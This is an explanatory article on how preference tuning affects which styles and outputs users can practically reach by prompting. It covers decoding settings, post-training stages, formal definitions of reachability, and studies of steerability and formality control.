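# Which outputs become unreachable by prompting after preference tuning

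## Base models, preference tuning and prompts

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Companies turn it into a chat assistant by training it further. One part of that training, preference tuning, makes the replies people prefer more likely and the replies they reject less likely. It shapes how nearly every widely used chatbot responds. Some users find that certain styles or viewpoints have become very hard to get from tuned models. They reword their requests and still receive the same assistant prose.

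Barry, a software maker from Dundee, described such a case with an older ChatGPT in a post on OpenAI's community forum titled *I am getting more frustrated with chaGPT and here is why!*. Barry wanted an email to a music magazine about advertising a program for musicians. The standing instructions in Barry's account asked for a conversational tone and no fluff, and banned the phrase "reaching out". The first draft opened with "I hope this email finds you well" and included "reaching out". The second left out the opening but still included the banned phrase. Barry then had ChatGPT write a better set of standing instructions, which repeated the ban, but the next draft contained both phrases again.

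Newer models do similar things. In one case from van Nuenen's *Voice Under Revision* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed "I became worried" to "Something inside me shifted" when asked to improve a story while preserving the author's voice.

Barry wanted a short, plain email. The web holds millions of these, and ChatGPT's underlying model learned from the web, so the text he wanted surely had some chance of coming out. His story does not settle whether any prompt that a person would plausibly write could have produced it, or how much trying that would have taken. Another forum member advised pasting in examples of the style he wanted, which might well have worked.

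### How a model chooses its words

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from all the tokens before it. The last step of the computation gives every token a probability above zero, so no text is strictly impossible for the model itself.

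Small differences in token probability multiply, though. If training cuts the probability of each token in a hundred-token note by a tenth, the whole note becomes about 38,000 times less likely. But any exact text of that length is already very improbable, and users seldom want an exact text. Barry would have accepted any of a huge number of plain emails, so what mattered was their combined probability.

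In decoding, a program turns the model's probabilities into a reply by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so the second most likely token never appears, whether its probability is 49 per cent or 1 per cent. Sampling picks each token at random according to the probabilities, which can be adjusted with a setting called temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, lower values favour the likely tokens more, and higher values make the probabilities more even. If two candidates have probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 94 and 6.

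Many systems also exclude unlikely tokens. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and used a cut-off called top-p, which kept only the most likely tokens that together make up 95 per cent of the probability. Under such a rule, a token with a probability of 1 per cent may never be chosen. Whether a model can produce a text therefore depends on the decoding settings as well as the model, and in an ordinary chat app the company chooses those settings. Raising the temperature would be an imperfect remedy because it makes every rare wording more common, including nonsense.

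### What a prompt contains

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, before any training to act as an assistant. It treats a prompt as the beginning of a document. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training the same base model further, named Bush, gave the dates of his presidency and stopped.

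Plain requests therefore work badly on a base model. Asked for the capital of France, it may continue with a question about the capital of Germany, because lists of questions are common documents. The usual workaround is to build a document in which the wanted text comes next. For example, someone could paste in five of Barry's old emails, add a new subject line, and let the model write the email. The old emails are in-context examples, which are samples in the prompt that the model imitates without any change to its weights (the numbers learned in training).

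A tuned model, meaning a model after its further training, receives more than the words a user types. A chat template wraps each message in special markers that give its role. The system role holds the system prompt, which contains standing instructions, usually from the company or developer behind the product. The user role holds what the person typed, and the assistant role holds the model's earlier replies. In Lambert's example, the system prompt asks for a friendly chatbot that talks like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The template ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. The model receives all of this text, including the markers, as a single sequence of tokens.

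An ordinary chat user controls a modest share of that run. The user writes the messages and can paste examples into them, but the model receives those examples inside a user turn, as material to respond to rather than as a document to extend. The user cannot change the template or write the first few words of the assistant's reply. The company's own instructions come before the user's, and the user may not be able to see them. Developers who pay for direct access can usually write a system prompt and sometimes set the temperature. Researchers who have the weights on their own machines can change everything.

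Chat products offer extra controls. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) describes custom instructions, which apply to all new conversations, and a memory of what the user has said before. Users can also pick a "Base style and tone" from a menu. The choice of control can matter a good deal. ChatGPT used to use em dashes even when users told it not to, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*. In November 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would now comply if the request was in the custom instructions, but Digital Trends warned that the same request typed into a conversation might still fail. This kind of limit can evidently disappear from one release to the next.

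### From base model to assistant

Post-training is all the training that comes after the base model. Its classic form dates from 2022, when OpenAI described InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) normally comes first. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the texts are now conversations in the chat template, and it is trained to predict only the assistant's turns. It learns to answer and then stop. InstructGPT used about 10,000 examples, mostly written by people, while Tülu 3 used about a million, most of which came from other language models.

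In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two or more replies to the same prompt and say which is better. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, usually a copy of the SFT model with its output changed to a single number, to score preferred replies above rejected ones. The language model then writes replies to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Unlike SFT, which trains the model to imitate one reply token by token, RLHF judges whole replies and also makes low-scoring ones less likely.

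A reward model is a stand-in for human judgement, and a model trained against it for too long produces replies that score well but read badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the model it started from. InstructGPT starts from the SFT model, while some experiments start directly from the base model. The lighter the penalty, the more the reward can change the starting model's existing behaviour. The exact formula for this balance is directly relevant to how rare a disfavoured style becomes.

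Direct preference optimization (DPO), an alternative from 2023, aims at the same balance without a separate reward model. It takes pairs of replies, one chosen and one rejected, and adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, again using the starting model as the point of comparison. Lambert prints two answers to the question "What is RLHF?", from the 70B version of Tülu 3 before and after its DPO stage. The first is four paragraphs of plain prose. The second has much the same content but is longer, with numbered points, bold headings and a list of applications. The preferences can also come from a model. Some of the pairs used to train the Instruct version of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute, reflect a GPT model's judgments.

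The newest kind of post-training is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which replaces the reward model with a test. The test might check whether the answer to a maths problem matches the known answer, or whether a piece of code runs correctly. Developers use this stage to improve maths, programming and step-by-step reasoning. The reward does not depend on anyone's taste in prose, but the training may still change how a model writes.

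RLHF and DPO are preference tuning because both learn from judgements that one reply is better than another, but SFT and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks are not. The distinction is less clear in practice. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from 2025, finished training with a stage that mixed checkable problems with reward models for general preferences. A model can also pick up the effects of preference tuning through text from other models. As Karouzos and colleagues describe, the SFT data for Olmo 3 Instruct includes text from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, which are all tuned models. Olmo 3 can therefore pick up habits from their preference tuning before its own begins.

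### Why studies often cannot separate the stages

Most of the evidence about lost styles and viewpoints comes from comparing a base model with a finished one, or from finished models alone. The leading companies publish neither their base models nor the details of their training. Van Nuenen, who tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, therefore states that the study's design cannot separate the effects of the original training data from those of later tuning or the product's default settings. Even developers who release their finished weights sometimes withhold the base model, as Alibaba did with Qwen 3 32B.

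Some developers release a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) after every stage, which makes closer comparisons possible. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published checkpoints after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, along with the training data. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies another such release, but they remain uncommon. *Represented but misread* (2026) studies how post-training changes what models do with the information they hold, and stage-by-stage checkpoints were available for three of its base models. One of them, Apertus 1.5 8B, went through reinforcement learning before DPO and had a further alignment stage at the end, so any effect of DPO in that model comes on top of different earlier training.

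Studies that cover many models tend to group the training stages after SFT together. *Coopshift* (2026), on cooperation between language models, compares base, SFT and "Aligned" checkpoints. The aligned checkpoint comes from DPO in Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and several others, from RLHF in InternLM2, and from a reinforcement learning method known mainly for its use on maths problems in DeepSeekMath. This grouping is reasonable for studying what happens after SFT, but it cannot isolate the effect of preference tuning.

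Even with a full set of checkpoints, it is hard to separate the effect of a training stage's method from that of its data, because each stage changes both. If a model loses a casual register during SFT, the cause may be imitation itself or a lack of casual writing in the examples. Karouzos and colleagues found no earlier study of falling variety that had separated the two. The base model is also not always free of assistant-like text. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately mixed a good deal of it, including instructions and worked-out reasoning, into the last part of Olmo 3's base training. A difference between a base model and its finished version is therefore evidence about post-training in general, but it is not enough to support a claim about preference tuning in particular.

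### What tuning is supposed to remove

Much of what a base model can produce is useless to someone who wants an answer. The model rambles, invents further questions, and repeats abuse and errors that are common in its training data. Developers tune models to make such output rare. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) describes this narrowing as the intended effect of tuning, which should make desirable behaviour reliable and undesirable behaviour rare. A model that gave dangerous medical advice once in fifty replies would have a wider range of outputs than one that never did, but nobody should want that extra range.

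Tuning also makes many outputs easier to reach. Barry could get an email from ChatGPT by asking for one in a single sentence. With a base model, he would have had to construct a document for the model to continue, which most people would never think to do.

Preference data records what raters liked in the replies they saw. Lambert gives two replies to someone who panics about a presentation the next day. One bluntly tells them they'll be fine and should practise a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other sympathises first, then suggests a single practice run and some rest. If raters mostly choose the sympathetic reply, training on their choices makes bluntness less likely, even though nothing is wrong with the blunt reply and some people would prefer it. Dierking and colleagues make the same point about viewpoints, where training that suppresses bad answers can also suppress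 legitimate ones.

Someone who wants bluntness needs to be able to get it by asking. Dierking and colleagues distinguish a model's default behaviour, which is what it does when the prompt names no style or viewpoint, from its steerability, which is how faithfully it adopts one that the prompt asks for. In their example, an assistant may reasonably suggest a dish with meat or cheese to a stranger, provided that it changes the recipe on learning that the stranger is vegan. By that standard, a polished, sympathetic default is not a fault in a chatbot. Barry complained that the default persisted despite repeated and explicit instructions to drop it.

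## What it means for a prompt to reach an output

Whether Barry could have gotten his plain email depends on which prompts he could have tried and how long he was willing to keep trying. Researchers describe such questions with terms from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system, such as an aircraft, into a desired state by choosing its inputs.

### Reachable outputs and reachable sets

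*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a system whose state is the text so far and whose inputs are the tokens a user adds. An output is reachable from a starting text that the user cannot change if adding some prompt to that text makes the model produce the output. The reachable set is the set of all outputs reachable from that starting text. The paper excludes the trivial case in which the user writes the output into the transcript directly and the model does nothing.

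Nobody can check every possible text, but an experiment can estimate a related quantity called k-epsilon controllability. It is defined on a collection of pairs, each consisting of a starting text and a wanted output. A model is k-epsilon controllable on that collection if the share of wanted outputs that no prompt of up to k tokens can reach is at most epsilon. With k at 10 and epsilon at 0.03, for example, no more than 3 in 100 wanted outputs are unreachable by every prompt of up to ten tokens.

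The experiment covered three base models: Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. The starting texts were fragments of Wikipedia articles, and the target was always a single token. In the first test, the target was the token that came next in the article. Across 5,000 fragments, a prompt of at most ten tokens made the model output it at least 97 per cent of the time. In the second test, Bhargava and colleagues took 25 fragments, targeted each of the model's 75 most likely next tokens, and reached at least 85 per cent of them.

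They then drew targets at random from the whole vocabulary, including the tokens the model ranked least likely. Falcon-7b produced only 46 per cent of these. Among the tokens they reached, the original rank had little effect on how long the prompt had to be, and adding four tokens or fewer sometimes made one of the least likely tokens the most likely. So a low probability before prompting is weak evidence that prompting will fail.

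These results apply only loosely to Barry's email. A prompt that forces the first word of a blunt reply does not guarantee the second word, let alone the tone of the whole reply. The models used greedy decoding, so a prompt succeeded only if it made the target the model's top choice, whereas chat products usually sample. An automated search found the prompts, and no user would write them. The search could also have missed prompts that work, so the percentages are lower bounds. All three models were base models, so the results cannot show what preference tuning does.

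Bhargava and colleagues also proved that, for a single attention layer (the part of a model that passes information between tokens), no prompt of a given length can produce certain outputs, and that longer prompts leave fewer outputs unreachable. *When control meets large language models*, a 2026 review, repeats their definitions and treats the successful searches as a lower bound on the reachable set and the theorem as an upper bound.

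### Reaching a meaning instead of a string

Barry had no exact email in mind, so a definition based on exact outputs fits his problem badly. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) instead defines reaching in terms of meanings. A meaning is a set of sentences that some classifier treats as equivalent, even if they share no words. A model reaches a meaning if it produces any sentence in the set. The paper adds a probability threshold, and calls a model controllable if a user can almost surely get it to produce any meaning in a finite number of steps.

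Suppose a million different emails would satisfy Barry, and each has a probability of one in ten million. He would almost never get any particular one, but each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of producing one of them. The same applies to viewpoints. Many possible essays make the case against a new airport, and someone who wants that case made would accept any of them.

The difficulty then lies in the classifier, because someone has to decide which texts count as plain, blunt or conservative. Soatto and colleagues admit that if half the people labeling a sentence call it toxic and half call it tame, the meaning of both words is uncertain. An email that Barry finds plain might seem rude to a magazine editor.

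Soatto and colleagues also consider only meaningful text, roughly anything a person could have written and posted on the internet. Bhargava and colleagues object that this makes the results hard to apply, because real systems can receive gibberish and the theory makes no prediction about what happens then. The objection is fair for anyone worried about attacks, but the restriction seems like an advantage for studying what ordinary users can get, since they write sentences. Soatto and colleagues even suggest a human time limit, "a work day of the prompt engineer".

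Their conclusion that chatbots are controllable deserves less weight than the definition, because it depends on a postulate that, roughly, every meaningful sentence has some meaningful input that leads to it. They call this postulate the most fragile part of their analysis and say that testing it is not yet feasible.

### Why "possible" is too weak a test

*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) explains that the softmax, a model's last step, gives every token a probability above zero. If "reachable" only meant "possible", every text would be reachable from every prompt before and after tuning, so no style could be lost.

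Decoding rules can reduce a token's probability to exactly zero. Besides the top-p cut-off, *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) describes top-k, which keeps a fixed number of the likeliest tokens, and min-p, which drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. If that fraction is a tenth and the top token has 80 per cent, min-p drops every token under 8 per cent. Greedy decoding always picks the top token, so it can never produce a token that doesn't rank first for any input, and some tokens may never do so. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, found such tokens in 13 of 150 models. All 13 were translation models, and the tokens were mostly rare junk entries in the vocabulary, so this limit cannot explain a missing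 style.

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves, under certain assumptions, that if a model still gives a behaviour some probability, some prompt can elicit it. But a prompt can exist without anyone being able to find it. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) make this point in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* about their related proof that models of the usual design can almost always produce any output from some input. The inputs in that proof are also lists of numbers inside the model, which need not correspond to any words a person could type.

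The number of replies a user has to sample depends on p, the probability that the prompt produces an acceptable reply each time. The chance that n independent replies are all unacceptable is (1 − p)^n, so a 95 per cent chance of at least one acceptable reply takes ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) replies.

| Chance of success per reply | Replies needed for a 95% chance of one success |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
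| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

At a minute per reply, 299 replies take five hours to read and 29,956 take about 500 hours. A program that could recognise a good reply would make this much faster, but someone using a chat app has to read the replies themselves. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) use a more general version of the formula in *GenCtrl* to decide how many replies they need to estimate a reachable set.

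By the same formula, a user who will make only five attempts needs a prompt that succeeds 45 per cent of the time to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. Barry reported three failed drafts. Even if each draft had a 63 per cent chance of being acceptable, three in a row would fail about one time in twenty. His three failures show that the model was unreliable, but they are very weak evidence that the email was unreachable.

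Much longer runs of failure do occur. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions from three small tuned models. They also trained a classifier to judge answers from the model's internal activity. For 9 per cent of the questions, the classifier scored the correct answer above every wrong one, yet the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts and the researchers had to add it by hand. The softmax gave each of those answers some probability, but asking again was not a practical way to get them.

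Dictation is another problem for the "possible" test. A user can write an email, paste it into the chat and tell the model to repeat it word for word. Most chatbots will do this for most harmless texts, so nearly every harmless text has a prompt that produces it with near certainty, even though the user gains nothing by getting back what they already wrote.

### Four choices that settle whether an output is reachable

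A useful definition has to rule out both endless resampling and dictating the output in the prompt. It can do so by fixing in advance the target set, the permitted prompts, the effort allowed and the required success rate. An output is then reachable from a given starting context if some permitted prompt produces a reply in the target set within that effort and at that rate. It is practically unreachable if it has nonzero probability but no permitted prompt meets those conditions.

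The target set contains every reply that would count as success. When the target is a style, researchers often need to define it with a score and a margin of error. Cheng and colleagues, for example, have a program rate a text's formality from 0 to 1 and accept a result close enough to the requested value. If the margin is too wide, the usual assistant prose counts as a success, and if it is too narrow, an easy style can look unreachable.

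The permitted prompts depend on who is asking, and this choice can change whether an output counts as reachable. Cheng and colleagues tested whether three small tuned models could produce text at any requested level of formality. None covered the whole scale when given a plain request and five turns of feedback, but two did when the first request included five examples.

The effort of reaching an output can be measured in replies, messages, minutes or money. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) gave people five attempts to steer an image model towards a picture, which is probably more than many users would make. People also reword their requests, so the chance of success changes between attempts. If four versions of a request each have a 5 per cent chance and a fifth has 60 per cent, a user who tries all five succeeds about 67 per cent of the time.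 Nearly all of that chance comes from the fifth version, so finding a better wording usually helps far more than pressing "regenerate".

The success rate is the share of prompting efforts that end with a reply in the target set. For someone who wants one good poem, a rate of 50 per cent may be fine. A company that sends thousands of unchecked automatic emails a day would need a rate close to 100 per cent on the first attempt.

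For Barry, the target set might be all emails about his program that he would be willing to send and that use neither "I hope this email finds you well" nor "reaching out". The permitted prompts might be anything he could type or paste into the chat or his custom instructions. He might allow five drafts and require that at least one be in the target set nine times in ten. The email would then be reachable if he could find a prompt that gave each draft at least about a 37 per cent chance of success. Pasting in sample emails, as another forum member advised, is permitted, so his email may have been reachable.

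Whether a model can reach an output can depend on the prompts, scoring method and starting contexts chosen for the test. Cheng and colleagues caution that their mathematical guarantees hold only for the ones they chose. A claim that a model "cannot" write bluntly is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who is prompting the model and how much effort they made.

### Hard cases

A similar problem arises in testing whether a model has memorised a passage from its training data. In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) point out that finding a prompt that elicits the passage is useless as a test if the prompt can contain the passage, so they require the prompt to be shorter than the text it elicits.

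A rule based on length works less well for styles. Five old emails pasted in as examples are longer than the one new email they produce, yet the model still has to write the new one. Short prompts can also mislead, since "count from 1 to 1000", an example from Schwarzschild and colleagues, yields a very long text that the model need not have memorised. A better rule for styles is that the prompt may describe or show the style but may not supply the wording of the reply. One can check this by changing the subject and keeping the rest of the prompt. A prompt that reaches Barry's plain style should also produce a plain complaint to a landlord, which a prompt that dictates the email's wording cannot do.

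The same output can be practically unreachable for customers and reachable for attackers. Suppose a search program finds a string of junk characters that makes a chatbot write curt emails. A customer would never have typed that string on their own, so it does not make curt emails reachable for them. But a company that wants to keep a model from giving dangerous instructions has to count such strings, because an attacker can run the same kind of search. If someone posted the string on a forum, the output could become reachable for customers too, since anyone can paste it.

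Vafa and colleagues note that two people with the same goal may steer a model differently. A professional who knows that examples often work better than adjectives might get the plain email on the first try, while a novice might fail to get it at all. The output is then reachable for professionals but perhaps not for anyone else, so researchers should report which group they tested.

An average success rate can hide differences between users. Suppose that 10 per cent of first attempts succeed. If every user has the same 10 per cent chance on each attempt, about 65 per cent of users will have succeeded after ten attempts. But if one user in ten always succeeds and the rest never do, only 10 per cent will have succeeded after ten attempts. A single round of testing cannot distinguish these cases, even though more attempts would help users in the first, while those who fail in the second need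 instruction or a better interface.

A model may open a story in a sullen teenager's voice and end it in the voice of a helpful assistant. If each paragraph has a 90 per cent chance of staying in character, a ten-paragraph story has only a 35 per cent chance of staying in character throughout. In practice the result could be worse, because after one slip the model continues from text that is already in the wrong voice. The definition of the target set should therefore include length. A prompt may reach one sullen paragraph but not a whole sullen story, unless the effort allowed includes stopping the model and correcting it along the way.

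### Five reasons why an output may not appear

Even a careful finding that an output is practically unreachable does not establish the cause. The output may be rare by default, the model may refuse it, the model may not recognise what the user is asking for, the user may be unable to describe what they want, or the model may never have learned to produce it. More than one of these causes can apply, and they need different remedies.

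An output that is rare by default is a problem only when asking for it does not make it likely enough. If asking makes an output 50 times more likely, one that starts at 1 per cent rises to 50 per cent, which most users would find tolerable. One that starts at 0.01 per cent rises to only 0.5 per cent, and a user would need about 600 replies for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

A model that refuses a prompt may still be able to write the text. Refusal is easy to recognize when the model apologizes and suggests something else. It is harder to recognize when the model appears to comply but writes a milder version, such as a polemic that ends with a balanced paragraph. That output looks much like the output of a model that misunderstood the prompt.

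A model fails to recognise a request when it does not connect the words with the right kind of text. For example, a model asked for the dry humour of Dundee might produce haggis jokes. Researchers can distinguish this from refusal by showing the model several texts and asking which fits the description. If it chooses correctly but does not write such a text when asked, recognition is not the problem. If it chooses badly, including examples in the prompt may work even though naming the style did not.

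Vafa and colleagues observe that people's goals are often hard to articulate, which is one reason why people can't always get what a model can produce. Barry could name two phrases that he hated, but it is much harder to describe the manner of an email that isn't trying to sell anything, so his description may have been part of the problem. That doesn't seem to explain why his ban on "reaching out" failed. He stated the ban explicitly, ChatGPT did not refuse it, and a model that can write English can certainly write an email without that phrase. The remaining explanation is a default too strong for the instruction to overcome.

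Finally, the model may never have learned what the output requires, in which case no prompt will help unless it supplies the missing information. Research on facts shows that it is easy to conclude this too soon. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built a test from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia. They first gave each model the original passage, cut off just before the fact, and had it fill in the fact. If it was right more than half the time, they counted the fact as encoded, meaning stored in the weights. They then asked about the fact without the passage, in different wordings and from both directions. For example, a model might correctly say where Oasis played their first gig but be unable to name the famous band that first played at the Boardwalk club.

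GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning before the answer, they could not reliably recall 25 to 33 per cent of them. Such reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly. Models also did as well on backward questions as on forward ones when they only had to pick the right answer from a list. Many apparent gaps in knowledge were therefore failures of access, which the researchers could reveal just by changing how they asked. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes a simpler check, in which the researcher supplies the first token of the answer and the model completes the rest.

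Similar checks would work for a style such as bluntness. One could give a model several blunt emails to continue, or write the first few words of a blunt reply for it. If it continues convincingly, it has learned the style, and the ordinary request fails to elicit it. If it cannot, it may never have learned the style, though a single failed check is not proof. The percentages for facts do not apply to style, because a fact usually has one right answer, while bluntness varies by degree and depends on who is judging.

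## How reachability can be measured

When a chatbot doesn't write the email someone wants, either the model can't write such an email or the person hasn't found the prompt for it. Asking users whether they are satisfied doesn't show which is true. Vafa and colleagues separate the two with a formula and an experiment in which people try to recreate an output the model has already produced.

### Producible and reachable outputs

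Suppose Barry could score every possible email from 0 to 10. Let B be the score of the best email anyone could write, M the score of the best email the model can generate, and U the score of the email he ends up with. His shortfall then splits into two parts:

B − U = (B − M) + (M − U)

The producibility gap, B − M, is how many points the user loses because the model cannot generate the ideal email. The steerability gap, M − U, is how many the user loses because their prompts do not bring out the best email the model can generate. If B, M and U are 10, 9 and 4, the producibility gap is one point and the steerability gap is five. U depends on who writes the prompts, so steerability in this sense is a property of the model and its users together.

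Nobody can search everything a model might generate to find the output closest to a person's goal. Vafa and colleagues avoid this search by drawing an output from the model, showing it to someone, and asking them to get as close to it as possible by prompting the same model. Because the model generated the goal, the producibility gap is zero and any remaining distance is a steerability gap. The experimenter also knows exactly what the person is aiming for, which is rarely true with real users.

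Taken literally, the formula reveals little about language models, because they give nearly every text some probability and so can always produce the best possible email. Drawing the goals from the model also avoids this problem, because the goals are then outputs it generates in ordinary use rather than ones it might generate once in a trillion attempts.

### Recreating pictures and headlines

The larger of the two studies used ten image models, including versions of DALL-E and Stable Diffusion. Vafa and colleagues generated 554 goal pictures from ordinary captions. A person had five attempts to recreate each picture and saw the result after every attempt. Other people then compared the results with the goals. They rated 60 per cent of the results unsatisfactory and would have been very satisfied with only 10 per cent.

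Trying again helped only modestly. The fifth picture was closer to the goal than the first in 62 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Across models, the rate ranged from 51 per cent for one version of Stable Diffusion to 74 per cent for Photon-flash.

A user's best attempt beat their first by 23 per cent on an automatic measure of similarity, but some of that gain could be luck, because the best of five attempts can beat the first by chance. To estimate how much was luck, the researchers gave GPT-4o only the user's first prompt, without the goal or any of the pictures, and asked it for variations. With as many rewrites as the user had, this method achieved 52 per cent of the human improvement, and with 20 rewrites it achieved 87 per cent. The comparison doesn't isolate luck completely, since the instruction asked for "more detailed" variations and adding detail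 may help in general. Still, people seem to have learned rather little from the pictures they saw.

Poor descriptions were only part of the problem. Judges also compared each prompt with the goal and with the picture it had produced. For 54 per cent of first attempts, they thought the prompt described the goal better than it described the resulting picture. In those cases the user had done a reasonable job and the model had not followed the description.

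In a separate experiment with 500 people, some users wrote one prompt and then chose repeatedly between variations that the program suggested. When the suggestions were tuned to be useful, the last picture was better than the first 74 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for people who rewrote their prompts. The program made the variations by altering numbers inside the model, which an ordinary user cannot do, so the better steering came from the interface rather than from better prompts.

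The study of language models was much smaller. Five tuned models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rewrote real news headlines in particular styles and tones to produce 118 goal headlines. Participants saw the original headline and the goal, and had five attempts to prompt a model to turn one into the other. They could not use words that appeared only in the goal, so they could not dictate it. Raters were very satisfied with the results 17 per cent of the time. They judged the last headline closer to the goal than the first in 47 per cent of cases, so rewording the prompt did not help on average.

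One user had to get a model to turn a headline about what James Gandolfini's son learned last night into "Progeny of 'Sopranos' Icon: A Critical Analysis of Michael Gandolfini's Artistic Evolution". The user first asked for something like a sceptical scientific article, and the model produced a headline that already contained "Artistic Evolution" and "A Critical Examination". After the user reworded the request four times, the model produced "A New Voice in Artistic Lineage: Michael Gandolfini Explores Depths of Character", which most readers would probably consider further from the target than the first attempt.

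These results likely understate what people can get in practice. Users had to get close to one particular headline rather than any that suited them. They also could not use words from the goal, which ruled out some natural requests, such as asking for "a critical analysis". The models date from 2024. The study supports the claim that people struggle to improve a prompt by trial and error better than it supports the claim that 83 per cent of headlines are out of reach.

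### Sampling prompts with GenCtrl

Human testers are slow and expensive, so Cheng and colleagues use a program that draws prompts at random instead. Their toolkit, GenCtrl, also replaces the single goal text with a measurable property, such as how formal a reply is.

The tester chooses a readout map, a function that turns each reply into a number or a category, such as a formality score from 0 (very casual) to 1 (very formal). The tester also sets a tolerance. A tolerance of 0.1 divides this scale into ten equal bins. The quantised reachable set contains every score within the tolerance of a score that some permitted input produces.

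The tester then fixes a starting text, a number of turns and a distribution of inputs. A simple distribution might use the request "Generate a story that is X formal" and draw X at random. The program draws an input, runs the conversation, scores the last reply and starts again. Once it has enough scores, it counts every score within the tolerance of an observed one as reachable.

How many scores are enough depends on p, the threshold below which the tester treats a bin as too rare to matter. The calculation extends the earlier one for repeated attempts from one acceptable outcome to N bins. The chance that m independent draws miss at least one bin with probability p or more is at most N(1 − p)^m. Requiring this to be no greater than δ, the accepted risk of error, gives the sampling theorem:

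m ≥ ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p)

The number of draws must also be at least N, since one draw can fill only one bin.

With ten bins, a threshold of 1 per cent and 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05), the program needs 528 draws, since ln(0.05/10) / ln(0.99) ≈ 527.2. If none lands in the most casual bin, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that inputs from this distribution produce such a reply less than 1 per cent of the time.

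| Threshold p | 1 bin | 10 bins | 100 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 104 | 149 |
| 1% | 299 | 528 | 757 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,296 | 7,598 |

Increasing the number of bins from ten to a hundred raises the number of draws required by less than half, but lowering the threshold tenfold raises it about tenfold. Cheng and colleagues used a threshold of 5 per cent in their experiments, which requires 104 draws for ten bins. When they checked the theorem on one model, about 40 draws would have been enough. Because the theorem makes no assumptions about how the model works, it can require more draws than necessary.

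All of this concerns one starting text, but a user may begin in the middle of any conversation. A bin belongs to the controllable set if the model can reach it from nearly every starting text, meaning at least a share 1 − α of them. The program draws k starting texts, estimates the reachable set for each, and keeps only the bins that appear in all of them. The number of starting texts it needs is

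k ≥ ln(ε × δ′) / ln(1 − α)

where ε limits how much the estimate may wrongly include and δ′ is the risk of exceeding that limit. With α at 0.1 and the other two at 0.05, k is 57. Each of the 57 reachable sets then needs a much stricter test than 95 per cent confidence, because 57 separate risks of 5 per cent would leave almost no confidence in the combined result. The software works out the cheapest way to divide up the risk.

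Keeping only the bins that appear in every draw can exclude bins that belong in the controllable set. Suppose a model can reach a casual tone from 95 per cent of starting texts and never from the rest. That tone belongs in the set when α is 0.1, but it would appear in all 57 draws only about 5 per cent of the time. The estimate is certain to include a bin only if the model can reach it from every starting text, although Cheng and colleagues state that it never leaves out a bin that belongs. A bin's inclusion in the estimated set is therefore good evidence of control, but a missing bin may still be reachable from most starting texts.

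### What GenCtrl found about formality

The main experiment on language used three small tuned models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. Another model wrote the conversation openings. A program then asked for a story at a random level of formality and, whenever the story missed that level, replied with the requested score and the actual score. Without examples in the request, all three models leaned towards formal text. With five examples, only Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole scale.

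A single turn with five examples gave Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B wider coverage than five turns of feedback without examples, but the reverse was true for SmolLM3-3B. Feedback also made the models overshoot, turning a story that was too casual into one that was too formal.

In the transcripts, Qwen3-4B usually picked the example closest to the requested level and changed a few words, which may explain why the examples worked so well. One example of a 25 per cent formal story was a remark about being tired. When the requested level was 25.65 per cent, the model wrote that it was tired of the weather. After one correction, it wrote a complaint about the rain instead, which scored almost exactly 25.65 per cent. These stories are single sentences, so covering the formality scale with them doesn't show that the model can write a whole casual story, or a casual email about music software.

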